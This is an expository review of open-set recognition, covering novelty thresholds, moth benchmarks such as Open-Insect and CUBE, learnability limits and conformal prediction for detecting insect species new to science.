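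A threshold set using only known inputs does not determine what share of unknown inputs the system will wrongly accept. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests a system that identifies dwarf statues by finding the most similar reference photograph. The test used 1,691 photographs of statues in the reference set and 1,691 of statues whose reference photographs had been removed. The threshold for each of three networks was set to accept 90% of the known statues. The system wrongly accepted 21.6% of the unknown statues with one network, 38.3% with another and 67.4% with the third.

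In the same study, however, a relative score rejected more of the unknown statues. When the developers based the threshold on the gap between the best-matching statue and the second-best, the best network accepted only about one unknown statue in thirteen, compared with one in five before. The gap is a relative measure, like softmax confidence, but it probably helps here because an unknown statue often resembles two known ones about equally. An undescribed moth with a single close relative in the label set would be harder to catch.

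Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a system that identifies which language model is running inside an AI agent, and tests it with 20 known models and 5 unknown ones:

| Target false alarm rate | Unknown models detected | Known models identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

The system detected at least 95.5% of the unknown models at all three targets when only 5 models were known and 20 were unknown. In that setting, an unknown model had fewer known ones to resemble.

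Zhao and colleagues describe a popular rule that rejects an input when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, set at its lowest confidence on any known example. The rule rejects almost no inputs from known classes, but a single blurred photograph of a known moth can set the threshold so low that the classifier accepts nearly every unknown moth.

A single threshold can also produce very different false alarm rates for different classes. Suppose the 1,000 photographs show a common moth 900 times and a rare one 100 times, and the 50 rejected photographs include 10 of the common moth and 40 of the rare one. The overall false alarm rate is 5%, but the rate is about 1% for the common moth and 40% for the rare one. Setting a separate threshold for each species would fix this if developers had enough photographs of each. Five images were enough to put a moth on the Central American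 list, but they are too few to estimate a 5% rate.

The false alarm rate is also wrong if the images come from a different source. A threshold set on sharp photographs taken by people will probably reject far more than 5% of the known moths in camera-trap images. Developers can correct this by setting the threshold on trap images that an expert has labelled. They can also tune it on examples of unknown classes, as Bendale and Boult did for OpenMax, but that optimises it for those particular unknowns.

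### Do better classifiers reject better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across a set of standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this must reflect differences between the benchmarks, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits. The comparison on ImageNet is more informative because many networks were tested on the same classes. There the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

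Much of the improvement that specialised methods had seemed to make over several years was available from training an ordinary classifier well. On TinyImageNet, the published AUROC was 57.7% for a simple confidence threshold, and specialised methods had reached 79.3%. Vaze and colleagues raised the simple threshold's AUROC to 82.7% by training the classifier for longer, with more varied versions of its training images and a few other standard improvements. Replacing confidence with the largest logit added another 0.3 points.

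Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are better calibrated, so their low confidence is a better sign of a new class. This explanation is weak because calibration concerns inputs that have a correct label. Better features are a more likely reason that more accurate networks are better at detecting new classes, and the familiarity hypothesis also predicts this link.

Detection can also be poor even when the correlation is high. In the same study, a classifier that was 86% accurate on known birds had an AUROC of only 79.3% on similar unknown ones. The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones mattered much more than how many there were. On ImageNet, choosing similar classes lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6.

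Later studies have confirmed the link in some settings. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) found it in networks that learn to recognise actions in videos from a few examples. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found it in vision-language classifiers, but not in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. The detector that was best at finding known objects was the worst at rejecting unknown ones. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports a network that classified known seizure types with an accuracy of only 55% to 74%. Its AUROC for unknown inputs was 64% with the energy and 55% with confidence, and the study attributes the limits on both to the mediocre classifier.

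Higher accuracy does not always come with better detection, however. Wang, Vaze and colleagues found that accuracy and out-of-distribution detection rose together on small datasets but moved in opposite directions on large ones. They also tested Mixup, which trains a classifier on blended pairs of images and their labels. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%, but cut the largest-logit score's average AUROC on images from other collections from 94.4% to 86.6%. On held-out classes, the AUROC barely changed. Blending probably makes the largest logits smaller, which removes part of the signal the score uses.

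For new species, the most relevant exception comes from Lang and colleagues. They trained networks to tell bird species apart while discouraging features that reveal the genus, family or order, because those shared features make a new species look like its relatives. A mild version raised the AUROC for held-out birds in known genera from 68.0% to 69.9% and left accuracy on known species almost unchanged. Stronger versions improved rejection further but reduced accuracy, and beyond a certain point rejection got worse too.

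## How well do rejection methods detect species new to science?

In tests on moths, the best rejection methods give a photograph of an unlisted species a higher novelty score than one of a listed species 86% to 96% of the time. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests that use described species in place of new ones. Direct evidence about species that are probably new to science is limited to 59 moths from one island. Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts where unlisted species are rare.

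### The Open-Insect benchmark

Chen and colleagues presented Open-Insect at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. It covers three regions, each with its own classifier. The label sets contain 2,497 moth species for northeastern North America, 2,603 for western Europe and 636 for Central America.

Each classifier is tested on three sets of unlisted species. The first stands in for undescribed species and consists of local moths, recorded in the region or within one degree of latitude and three degrees of longitude of it. There are 617 for northeastern North America, 458 for western Europe and 1,724 for Central America. The second contains 4,662 moths that occur in Australia and represents species that people might introduce from elsewhere. The third contains 35,000 photographs of animals other than moths, mostly other insects.

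The team tested 38 methods. Twenty-six are scores for a finished classifier, six change the training without adding data, and six train on auxiliary photographs. In the main comparison, every network was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so none had met the unlisted species in earlier training. The AUROCs for three of the methods were:

| Region | Method | Local moths | Australian moths | Non-moths |
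|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | Softmax confidence | 86.7% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| | Energy score | 72.8% | 78.2% | 91.0% |
| | Energy training with other moths | 87.4% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Western Europe | Softmax confidence | 86.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| | Energy score | 69.7% | 76.0% | 88.8% |
| | Energy training with other moths | 84.6% | 94.8% | 89.5% |
| Central America | Softmax confidence | 86.7% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
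| | Energy score | 85.3% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| | Energy training with other moths | 90.0% | 93.8% | 91.2% |

Local moths were the hardest to detect in every row. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their resemblance to related species on the list. In northeastern North America, 75% of the unlisted local species share a genus with a listed species, compared with 12% of the Australian species.

Relatedness does not fully explain how hard a species is to detect. With the Central American network, confidence has an AUROC of just 88.0% on the Australian moths, even though only 3% of them share a genus with a species on the Central American list, which should make them easy to detect. That network was trained on about 72,000 photographs, a twelfth as many as the North American one, and probably learned poorer features. This is a problem for species discovery because the places with the most undescribed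 insects tend to have the fewest labelled photographs.

### Why newer scores lose

On local moths in northeastern North America, softmax confidence beat the energy score by 14 percentage points and the largest logit by 13. Among scores for an already trained classifier, only two variants of softmax confidence matched it. OpenMax had an AUROC of 70.0% on local moths and only 63.8% on animals other than moths.

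*Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025), the first version of the benchmark paper, suggests that newer scores suit a different problem. Their developers usually test them on unknown classes that differ greatly from the known ones and come from different image collections. The table gives this some support. In northeastern North America, the energy score trails confidence by 14 points on local moths but by only about 3 on non-moths, and in Central America it beats confidence on non-moths.

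Confidence depends only on the difference between the other two scores, the largest logit and the negative energy. In northeastern North America, each of those two scores separates local moths poorly, with AUROCs of 73.8% and 72.8%, but their difference separates them well. The overall level of the logits was therefore of little use, and the useful signal was in how the logits of listed species compared with one another. An unlisted moth with several relatives in the label set may match two or three of them about equally well, which lowers the confidence even when all the logits are high.

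Uneven training data could only partly explain why the level was so uninformative. Some listed moths have hundreds of photographs and others only a handful, and a network may give lower logits to those with few, which makes them look new. But the Central American data are uneven too, and there the energy score was only 1.4 points behind on local moths.

Training can make the level of the logits informative. After energy training with auxiliary moths, the energy score's result on local moths in northeastern North America rose to 87.2%, while the result for confidence from the same network fell to 81.9%. The best score therefore depends on the network's training, and a ranking from one benchmark may not hold for another.

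Some scores also vary by chance between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained each basic classifier three times on the same data. The nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 76.6%, 39.5% and 76.9% on local North American moths, and 95.8%, 20.4% and 94.8% on non-moths. In the second run, a beetle or spider usually scored as more familiar than a listed moth. A field project that trained one network and checked only its accuracy on listed species would not detect this problem. The AUROC for confidence varied by less than a percentage point on all three sets in that region, and confidence needs no extra data to set up.

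### Training on other moths

Auxiliary photographs helped most in Central America, where the label set is smallest. Chen and colleagues trained the network to assign high energy to photographs of 4,000 other moth species, using 20 photographs of each. For comparison, they repeated the training with TinyImageNet's images of everyday objects and animals.

| Auxiliary photographs | Local moths | Australian moths | Non-moths |
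|---|---|---|---|
| Other moths | 90.07% | 93.70% | 91.33% |
| TinyImageNet | 85.25% | 88.16% | 93.85% |

On local moths, the network trained with everyday images scored slightly below the 86.7% achieved by plain confidence from a network trained without auxiliary data. Training with everyday images was better only for detecting non-moths. Each kind of training helped with the unknowns that its examples resembled.

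With the total fixed at 80,000 photographs, using more auxiliary species and fewer photographs of each also improved the detection of local moths. A project should therefore probably photograph species it hasn't yet covered rather than take more pictures of ones it has.

If a genus contained held-out species but no listed ones, the team removed all its members from the auxiliary data, since the network could otherwise learn to reject the whole genus. They kept genera with both kinds. For example, *Abagrotis alternata* is a listed North American moth, *Abagrotis magnicupida* is held out, and the auxiliary photographs include *Abagrotis trigona*. This fairly simulates detecting a new species in a well-photographed genus, but it is an easier test than detecting one whose relatives nobody has photographed.

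The benefit was small or absent elsewhere. In northeastern North America, the best method with auxiliary data beat the best without it by 0.6 points. In western Europe, it did not beat confidence. The team trained each of these networks only once, so differences of this size may be noise.

### Moth or background

A detector could score well by responding to the background instead of the moth, since photographs of rare moths might have different backgrounds from photographs of common ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues used automatic tools to outline the moth in each photograph, then filled in either the moth or the background with a uniform colour. They checked the results by hand and kept 859 photographs of listed Central American species and 1,433 of unlisted local ones.

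| Image | AUROC | Accuracy on listed species |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Moth hidden | 46.6% | 1.6% |
| Background hidden | 76.0% | 64.1% |

Hiding the moth reduced detection to slightly below chance, even though its outline was still visible, so the background and the moth's posture were not enough for detection. Hiding the background lowered detection by only four points, and part of that loss may have occurred because the tools used to hide it often also cut off legs and antennae. The test covers one classifier and one score, softmax confidence, but for those it is good evidence that detection depends on the moth.

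### How distance in the family tree affects detection

Chen and colleagues' local set mixes close relatives with more distant ones, while Lang and colleagues separated the two. For species from listed genera, Lang and colleagues report AUROCs of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, much lower than the 86.7% for Chen and colleagues' local moths. But Lang and colleagues used the largest logit, while the 86.7% came from confidence. The largest logit had an AUROC of 73.8% on local North American moths, so the two studies may agree better than the first comparison suggests.

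The best system that Lang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 79.5% for insects from listed genera. It averaged five networks, all trained to suppress the traits that related species share.

The team also varied how finely the network divided the known birds. A network trained to name genera had an AUROC of 76.0% for detecting birds from unlisted genera, and one trained to name species did better on the same test. Developers who merge similar species to make classification easier may therefore make new species harder to detect.

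Most newly discovered species are probably close relatives of known ones. Taxonomists describe roughly 20 new species for every new genus, so most new species belong to genera that already have names, though a small label set may not include those genera. In Central America, 45% of the unlisted local moths share a genus with a listed one, and nearly all the rest share a family.

### The moths of Barro Colorado Island

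The 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island come closest to a direct test. Besides the 59 probably undescribed species, they show 74 unlisted species that have names, according to the first version of the paper. Only 25 of the named species appeared in the team's worldwide list of moths. Nineteen of those 25 were also among the held-out local moths, which supports using species from nearby areas as stand-ins.

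Chen and colleagues plotted the share of these photographs that each score for an already trained classifier detected, with false alarms capped at 5%. Scores with a higher AUROC on the held-out local moths also tended to detect more of the island's moths, so the benchmark seems to be a reasonable guide to choosing a score.

If the novelty scores of listed and unlisted species follow bell curves of the same width, a rough detection rate can be calculated from the AUROC. The AUROC of 86.7% for confidence on local Central American moths corresponds to catching about 47% of unlisted moths at a false alarm rate of 5%. The AUROCs for unlisted species from listed genera correspond to much lower detection rates, about 25% for insects and 16% for birds.

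The first version of the paper has more impressive figures, with six methods flagging between 94% and 99% of the photographs of the 59 probably undescribed species. But the team had chosen thresholds that caught 95% of the held-out local moths, without limiting false alarms. On the same bell-curve assumption, those thresholds would also flag roughly a third to a half of the photographs of listed species. Between 83% and 88% of the flagged island photographs showed unlisted species, but 133 of the 160 species in that test were unlisted, so flagging every photograph would also have given a high percentage.

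The set is too small for a precise estimate of the detection rate. If a method caught 30 of the 59 species, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 13 percentage points in each direction. If it caught all 59, it could still miss 5% of such species in general. The difference between 94% and 99% in the earlier test was six photographs.

A larger concern is that the photographs of listed moths used to set the threshold come from public databases, while those of unlisted moths come from a single expedition. If the expedition's lighting or camera made its pictures unusual, a detector might flag them for that reason. The best check would be to photograph many listed species on the island in the same way and count how many the detector flags. The earlier version included 27 listed species from the island, enough to begin such a check.

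It is also uncertain how many of the 59 are new. They were counted as new because they have no close match in a DNA library, but a described species that nobody has sequenced would not have one either. Some of the moths differ from their closest match by more than 7%, so they are very likely separate species, but those species may already have names.

No image-based method can detect cryptic species, however good its AUROC. Basset, Lamarre and colleagues (2025), who compared the diversity of cryptic species in 22 insect groups on the same island, describe such species as common among tropical insects.

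### CUBE and the 98.4% result

In October 2026, Tan and colleagues reported much higher scores on the Central American benchmark with CUBE, a method that learns a separate boundary for each listed species because a difficult unknown moth resembles only a few of them. For each auxiliary photograph, CUBE finds the listed species that the photograph most resembles and trains the network to lower the probabilities of those species.

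CUBE also gives each listed species a second logit that competes with its ordinary one. If z is the ordinary logit and e is the second, called the exit logit, the probability that the photograph shows something other than that species is

exp(e) / (exp(z) + exp(e)).

If z is 5, an exit logit of 3 gives a probability of 12%, and one of 7 gives 88%. The formula doesn't include the other listed species, so CUBE can reject a moth that resembles only one listed species. Softmax confidence handles this case badly. CUBE then checks whether the photograph's features are closer to those of a similar auxiliary species than to those of the predicted one. Finally, it uses BioCLIP, a model trained on images and names of organisms, to check whether the predicted name matches the photograph.

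The headline result is a mean AUROC of 98.4%, from a version of CUBE that also uses the place where each photograph was taken. This averages 96.0% on local moths, 99.7% on Australian moths and 99.5% on non-moths. Using location raised the score by 1.0 point on Australian moths but by only 0.2 on local ones. That is unsurprising, since most photographs of Australian moths presumably come from far outside Central America. But location would not help detect an Australian moth introduced to Panama. CUBE's score of 95.8% on local moths without location is more relevant to new species.

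Much of the improvement over the original benchmark seems to come from a better network. Using confidence scores, Chen and colleagues' network reached an AUROC of 86.7% on local moths. Tan and colleagues used a newer design, ConvNeXt-Tiny, with larger images, and reached 92.9% before adding any auxiliary data. A simple form of training on auxiliary moths raised this to 94.9%, and the rest of CUBE added about one more point.

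Earlier training could have inflated these scores if it included the supposedly unknown species. Tan and colleagues do not state how they initialised ConvNeXt-Tiny, but their short training schedule and low learning rate suggest that they started from a pretrained network. If they used the standard ImageNet collection of 1,000 classes, pretraining did not inflate the moth results, because Chen and colleagues found no moths in it. It could still have inflated the non-moth result, since some of those animals belong to ImageNet classes. Chen and colleagues left out the non-moth test for this reason when they used ImageNet pretraining. A larger pretraining collection could have included some of the moths too.

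BioCLIP was trained on some of the unlisted species. Chen and colleagues counted 187 of the 1,724 local moth species and 29 of the 4,662 Australian ones in its training data, and Tan and colleagues do not mention removing them. This probably made little difference to the moth scores, because adding BioCLIP's evidence changed the AUROC from 95.9% to 95.8% on local moths and left it at 98.7% on Australian moths. Adding that evidence raised the score on non-moths from 98.5% to 99.2%, so any effect of the earlier exposure would mainly be in the non-moth score.

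The Barro Colorado photographs are a cleaner test, because no pretraining collection could have contained the undescribed species under their own names. On the full set of 133 unlisted species, CUBE had an AUROC of 96.1%, the version with location had 95.7%, and the best competing method had 95.5%. By the bell-curve calculation, 96.1% corresponds to catching about 80% of unlisted moths at a false alarm rate of 5%.

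CUBE caught 95% of the island photographs at a false alarm rate of 16.1%. The benchmark has 18,163 test photographs of listed Central American moths. If Tan and colleagues used all of them, CUBE caught 187 unlisted moths at that threshold and wrongly flagged about 2,900 listed ones, so only 6% of its alerts were correct.

Methods with similar AUROCs can still differ greatly in this way. Two of the competing methods, CADRef and NovelBranch, had AUROCs of 93.1% and 94.3% on the island photographs. But Tan and colleagues also calculated the share of alerts that were real, averaged over all thresholds. It was 10.2% for CADRef, 24.5% for NovelBranch and 38.8% for CUBE.

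### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common unlisted species are. Suppose a camera trap takes 10,000 photographs, and a detector catches half of the unlisted moths at a false alarm rate of 5%, which is about what a detector based on the classifier's confidence would achieve on local Central American moths.

| Share of photographs showing unlisted species | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
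|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 350 | 81% |
| 6% | 300 | 470 | 39% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 9% |

If 6% of the moths are unlisted, an expert who checks all 770 alerts finds 300 unlisted moths. If 1% are unlisted, the expert checks 545 alerts and finds 50. Many of those 50 would belong to described species that the developers had left out. If undescribed species made up the same share as on Barro Colorado (59 out of 133), about 22 of the 50 would belong to species new to science, or one in every 25 alerts.

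A stricter threshold helps if the detector is good enough. If 1% of photographs show unlisted species, a detector that catches half of those photographs needs a false alarm rate of about 0.5% for half of its alerts to be real. On the bell-curve assumption, confidence would catch only about 16% of unlisted moths at that rate, while a detector with CUBE's AUROC on the island photographs would catch about 47%. The gain in AUROC from 86.7% to 96.1% therefore matters a great deal in practice. These estimates are fragile because they depend on the few listed moths with the most unusual scores.

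Rejection methods will probably perform worse in the field. Chen and colleagues used only high-resolution photographs, because few experts have labelled trap images. Jain and colleagues found that blurred and badly lit trap images greatly reduce accuracy even for listed species. If such images raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the detector in the 1% example would produce 1,485 false alerts alongside its 50 real ones.

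Rejection is useful for a survey that counts listed species, even when most alerts are wrong. In the 6% example, it cuts the share of unlisted moths among the photographs that receive a species name from 6% to about 3%, though it also sets aside 470 photographs of listed moths. It is less useful for a taxonomist looking for new species, because the same detector misses half of them, and those are likely to be the ones that most resemble a listed moth.

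## What can be guaranteed about classes that were never seen?

A test on held-out moths shows only how well a detector works on those moths. A guarantee would also have to cover unlisted species that nobody has tested, which is impossible without some assumption about those species. With suitable assumptions, developers can guarantee that a detector will catch a chosen share of unlisted moths, or that a chosen share of its outputs will include the right answer, but they can't guarantee the result for any particular photograph.

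### Why no method works for every unknown class

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method trained only on known classes can approach the lowest possible error rate for every possible set of unknown classes as its training data grow. The main obstacle is overlap, where inputs from known and unknown classes can look the same.

Suppose a classifier measures only wingspan. Listed moths are spread evenly between 20 and 30 mm, and unlisted ones measure 28 to 30 mm. If the classifier accepts everything from 20 to 30 mm, it gets every unlisted moth wrong. If it rejects everything above 28 mm, it gets a fifth of the listed moths wrong. When a share π of all moths is unlisted, the overall error rate is π for accepting and 0.2 × (1 − π) for rejecting, so accepting is better only if fewer than one moth in six is unlisted. The training photographs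 show only listed moths, so π cannot be estimated from them, however many there are.

AUROC does not depend on the share of unknown inputs, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for it. Suppose the unlisted moths might measure either 28 to 30 mm or 20 to 22 mm. A score that ranks the largest moths as most suspicious and the smallest as next most suspicious has an AUROC of 90% in the first case and 70% in the second. A score that treats the largest and smallest moths as equally suspicious has an AUROC of 80% in both cases. No score reaches 90% in both, and the training photographs do not show which case to expect.

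Removing the overlap is not enough, because a finite sample is always consistent with many different sets of unknowns. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) makes this point. The wingspans of the training moths have gaps between them, and an unlisted species could lie in any gap. A method that accepts only the exact wingspans in its training data rejects nearly every listed moth, while one that fills the gaps may accept the unlisted species. If a tenth of inputs are unknown, every method has an error rate of at least 9% in some cases, barely better than the 10% from never rejecting anything.

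Detection becomes possible if a gap of known size separates known and unknown inputs. If every unlisted moth differs from every listed one by more than 0.5 mm, a classifier that accepts only moths within 0.5 mm of a training moth will never accept an unlisted one. Its false alarms become rarer as the training moths fill the range. The range from 20 to 30 mm contains 20 steps of half a millimetre, and with 100 training moths, a new listed moth would fall in an empty step only about 0.6% of the time. But if the classifier used ten independent measurements, each with 20 steps, almost all of the roughly ten trillion combinations would be empty.

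Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a fixed gap if the two groups do not overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly, with a known maximum rate. They suggest that practical methods do better than the worst-case theory predicts because real data often have such properties. This is plausible for moths and beetles but much less so for a listed moth and its undescribed look-alike, and cryptic species overlap completely with their relatives.

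### A guarantee from unlabelled photographs

The impossibility results assume that developers have no data on the unknown classes. A camera trap can supply some, because its unlabelled images include moths of unlisted species. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) use unlabelled data like this to set a threshold that detects a chosen share of the unknowns. Their motivating example was a survey of freshwater insects.

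The method needs a set of photographs that show only listed species, a set of unlabelled images from the trap, and the share π of unlisted moths among the trap images. It works with any novelty score. Let F₀(x), Fₘ(x) and Fₐ(x) be the shares of listed moths, trap images and unlisted moths that score below x. Because the trap images are a mixture,

Fₘ(x) = (1 − π) F₀(x) + π Fₐ(x), so Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − π) F₀(x)] / π.

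Developers can estimate every term on the right of the second equation without identifying any unlisted moths. They then choose the highest threshold at which Fₐ is no more than, say, 5%.

Suppose there are 10,000 trap images and 10% of them show unlisted species. At one threshold, 70% of the photographs of listed species score below it, and so do 6,350 of the trap images. Of the 9,000 listed moths in the trap images, 70%, or 6,300, should score below the threshold, so the other 50 images below it should show unlisted moths. Flagging every image at or above the threshold would therefore catch 950 of the 1,000 unlisted moths, or 95%, but would also flag 2,700 listed ones.

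The estimate of 50 is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is fragile. An ordinary sampling error of 50 images would change it to 0 or 100. For this reason, the guarantee requires a lot of data. If developers aim to miss a share q of the unlisted moths, then with probability at least 1 − δ they miss no more than q + ε, provided that each set contains more than

½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

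photographs. With δ and ε both at 5%, that is about 315,000 photographs if 10% of the moths are unlisted, and 35 million if 1% are.

These requirements are stricter than necessary. In simulations with a target of 98%, 10,000 examples in each set and 10% unknowns, the method caught 97.5% of the unknowns on average. With 1% unknowns it caught 93.2%. With only 100 examples in each set, about one of them unknown, it caught 71%.

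Developers rarely know π exactly, but an upper bound is enough if unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones. An expert could estimate this bound by checking a random sample of trap images. However, a loose bound causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points. Even with the correct π and a target of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six small benchmark datasets and were higher on two image datasets.

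The guarantee holds no matter how poor the novelty score is. A random score would catch 95% of unlisted moths by flagging 95% of all moths. A good score reduces the false alarms while catching the same share of unlisted moths.

Two assumptions matter more in the field. Future unlisted moths must resemble those in the unlabelled images, although their share may change. The listed moths must also look the same in both sets. If the first set consists of sharp photographs taken by people, blurred trap images of listed moths will score higher than those photographs. The formula will then underestimate how many unlisted moths score below the threshold, so the developers will set the threshold too high and miss more unlisted moths than they promised.

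### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and it guarantees that the set contains the correct label in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This share is called the coverage.

Developers need calibration photographs that have known labels and that the classifier did not train on. For each one, they measure how badly the correct label fits, for example as one minus its softmax probability. When a new photograph arrives, they compute the same misfit for every label in the label set. Each label gets a p-value,

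p = (1 + number of calibration photographs with at least as large a misfit) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration photographs. For coverage of 90%, the output contains every label with a p-value above 10%.

With 99 calibration photographs, a label enters the set if at least ten of them have a misfit at least as large as its own. If the tenth-largest misfit is 0.85, every label with a probability of at least 0.15 enters the set, so a photograph whose four labels have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets the first two.

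The method assumes that the photographs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The misfit of the new photograph's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 misfits. The set omits that label only if its misfit is one of the ten largest, which happens 10% of the time. This is true even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be larger.

The coverage guarantee fails when the correct label is outside the label set, because the output cannot contain it. If 20% of moths are unlisted, coverage cannot exceed 80%. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that coverage can fall as low as the target minus the share of new labels, which is 70% here if the target is 90%. In one of their examples, half of the next labels are new, so a method with a 90% target achieves at most 50%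 coverage.

### Adding a label for new classes

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee with an extra label, called the joker, that stands for every class not yet observed. Adding it to every output would be safe but uninformative, so they use two tests to decide when to include it.

The first test looks for evidence that the photograph does not show a new species. It builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the species seen exactly once. In the earlier sample of 1,000 moths, there were 60 of these. If the next moth belongs to a new species, it becomes another species seen once, so the test compares it with those 60. A separate model, trained only on species that appeared at least twice, scores how familiar each photograph looks. The p-value is

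p = (1 + number of once-seen moths that look at least as familiar as the new one) / (n + 1),

where n is now the size of the whole sample. If 5 of the 60 look at least as familiar, p is 6/1,001, or 0.6%. If 40 do, p is 4.1%. The largest possible value is 61/1,001, or 6.1%, almost the same as the Good-Turing estimate of 6%.

The second test measures the evidence that the photograph does not show an observed species. It combines the results of similar tests for species seen once, twice, three times and so on. In the reported experiments, it used only the counts of each species and a random number, not the photograph itself.

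| Result of the tests | Output |
|---|---|
| Evidence against a new species only | Known labels |
| Evidence against an observed species only | Joker |
| Evidence against both or neither | Known labels and joker |

The known labels come from ordinary conformal prediction. Its permitted error rate and those of the two tests must add up to the total permitted error rate, which is 10% for 90% coverage. Suppose developers allow 8% for the known labels, 1.5% for the first test and 0.5% for the second, and the second test finds no evidence against an observed species. If a moth's p-value on the first test is 0.6%, which is below the 1.5% limit, the output contains only known labels. If the p-value is 4.1%, the output also includes the joker.

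This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for anyone looking for new species, because the 1.5% is a share of all photographs. If 6% of photographs show new species, the method could omit the joker for a quarter of those and still meet the guarantee. If developers instead allowed 6.1% for the first test and 3.9% for the known labels, the joker would never appear. Every output for a new species would then be wrong, but overall coverage would still be at least 90%.

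In practice, Xie and colleagues use cross-validation to choose how to divide the 10%, favouring small sets and penalising unnecessary jokers. Their proof does not cover a division chosen from the same data, but coverage held up in the experiments. They also put every class seen only once in the training set instead of the calibration set, and reweight the calibration data to compensate. This made the sets considerably smaller.

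In simulations with 2,000 observations and a target of 90%, the standard method fell below the target as new labels became more common, while the open-set method continued to meet it. In the hardest simulation, about a third of the next labels were new, so the standard method could not have exceeded 67%. In tests on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images and a target of 80%, the open-set method met the target at every sample size. The standard method fell short when there were few labelled images, because many test photographs showed people who did not appear in the labelled images.

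Faces drawn at random from one collection satisfy the exchangeability assumption, but the Central American moths do not. Their training and trap images come from different sources, and no species appears only once in the training set. The p-value for a new species would therefore always be about 1/99,000, and the method would almost never output the joker. Developers would need to calibrate the method on a random sample of labelled trap images that still included the rare species.

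*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) applies a related method, based on the missing mass, to generative models whose sampled answers may not include the correct one.

### Do the scores measure novelty?

These guarantees can hold even if the score is a poor measure of novelty. Li and colleagues argue that the common scores measure something other than novelty. Confidence reflects how certain the classifier is about which known class fits, and feature distance reflects how unusual the features are. Either score can therefore flag a moth from a listed species and miss one from an unlisted species.

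To see how well any score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown photographs, although a real detector has no unknown photographs to train on. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet's classes from the unknown ones in *ImageNet-OOD*. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. The team calls this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the features better. But the features that worked best for one collection of unknowns made detection worse on others.

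The team also tested how much an "other" class depends on its examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The "other" class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Even a perfect model of the known data would not solve the problem either. The probability that an input is unknown depends on how common such inputs are among unknown classes relative to known ones, and the model only gives how common they are among known ones. In one of the team's examples, known values are centred on 0 and unknown values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the known values as the score gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives about 92%, because its score ranks larger values as more unusual and the unknown values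 happen to be larger.

A proxy for novelty can still be useful if developers test it on relevant unknowns. Softmax confidence does not measure novelty, yet it detected unlisted local moths with an AUROC of about 87%, and how well different scores did on those moths was a reasonable guide to how well they did on Barro Colorado Island. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this requires some knowledge of that distribution. For undescribed species, that knowledge has to come from stand-ins or unlabelled field data, which developers also use to test proxies.

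The reply justifies using confidence to decide which photographs an expert should check first, but not treating a confidence of 60% as a 40% chance that the moth is new.

### What would a promise about one photograph require?

A detector that catches 95% of unlisted moths might catch every photograph of 19 equally common species and none of a twentieth. That average is enough for a survey that counts moths, but a taxonomist deciding whether to sequence one specimen's DNA needs to know how reliable the detector is on that specimen. Conformal coverage is also an average, and Xie and colleagues note that guaranteeing it for every possible input is impossible without stronger assumptions or infinite data.

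The taxonomist would want to know the probability that a given photograph shows an unlisted species. If 6% of moths are unlisted and photographs like this one are equally common among listed and unlisted moths, the probability is 6%. If such photographs are 20 times as common among unlisted moths, it is 56%, and if they are one-twentieth as common, it is 0.3%. Nobody can measure that ratio for unidentified species, and it could differ greatly between two photographs that the classifier labels with the same confidence.

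The rule based on a known gap guarantees that each individual moth it accepts is a listed one, but no one has established such a gap for photographs of moths.

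## What can be said about a new class beyond the fact that it is new?

When a classifier rejects an undescribed moth, it groups the moth with every beetle and blurred photograph it has also rejected. A taxonomist would learn more from the label "an unlisted species in this genus", or from knowing that six of the rejected photographs show the same moth.

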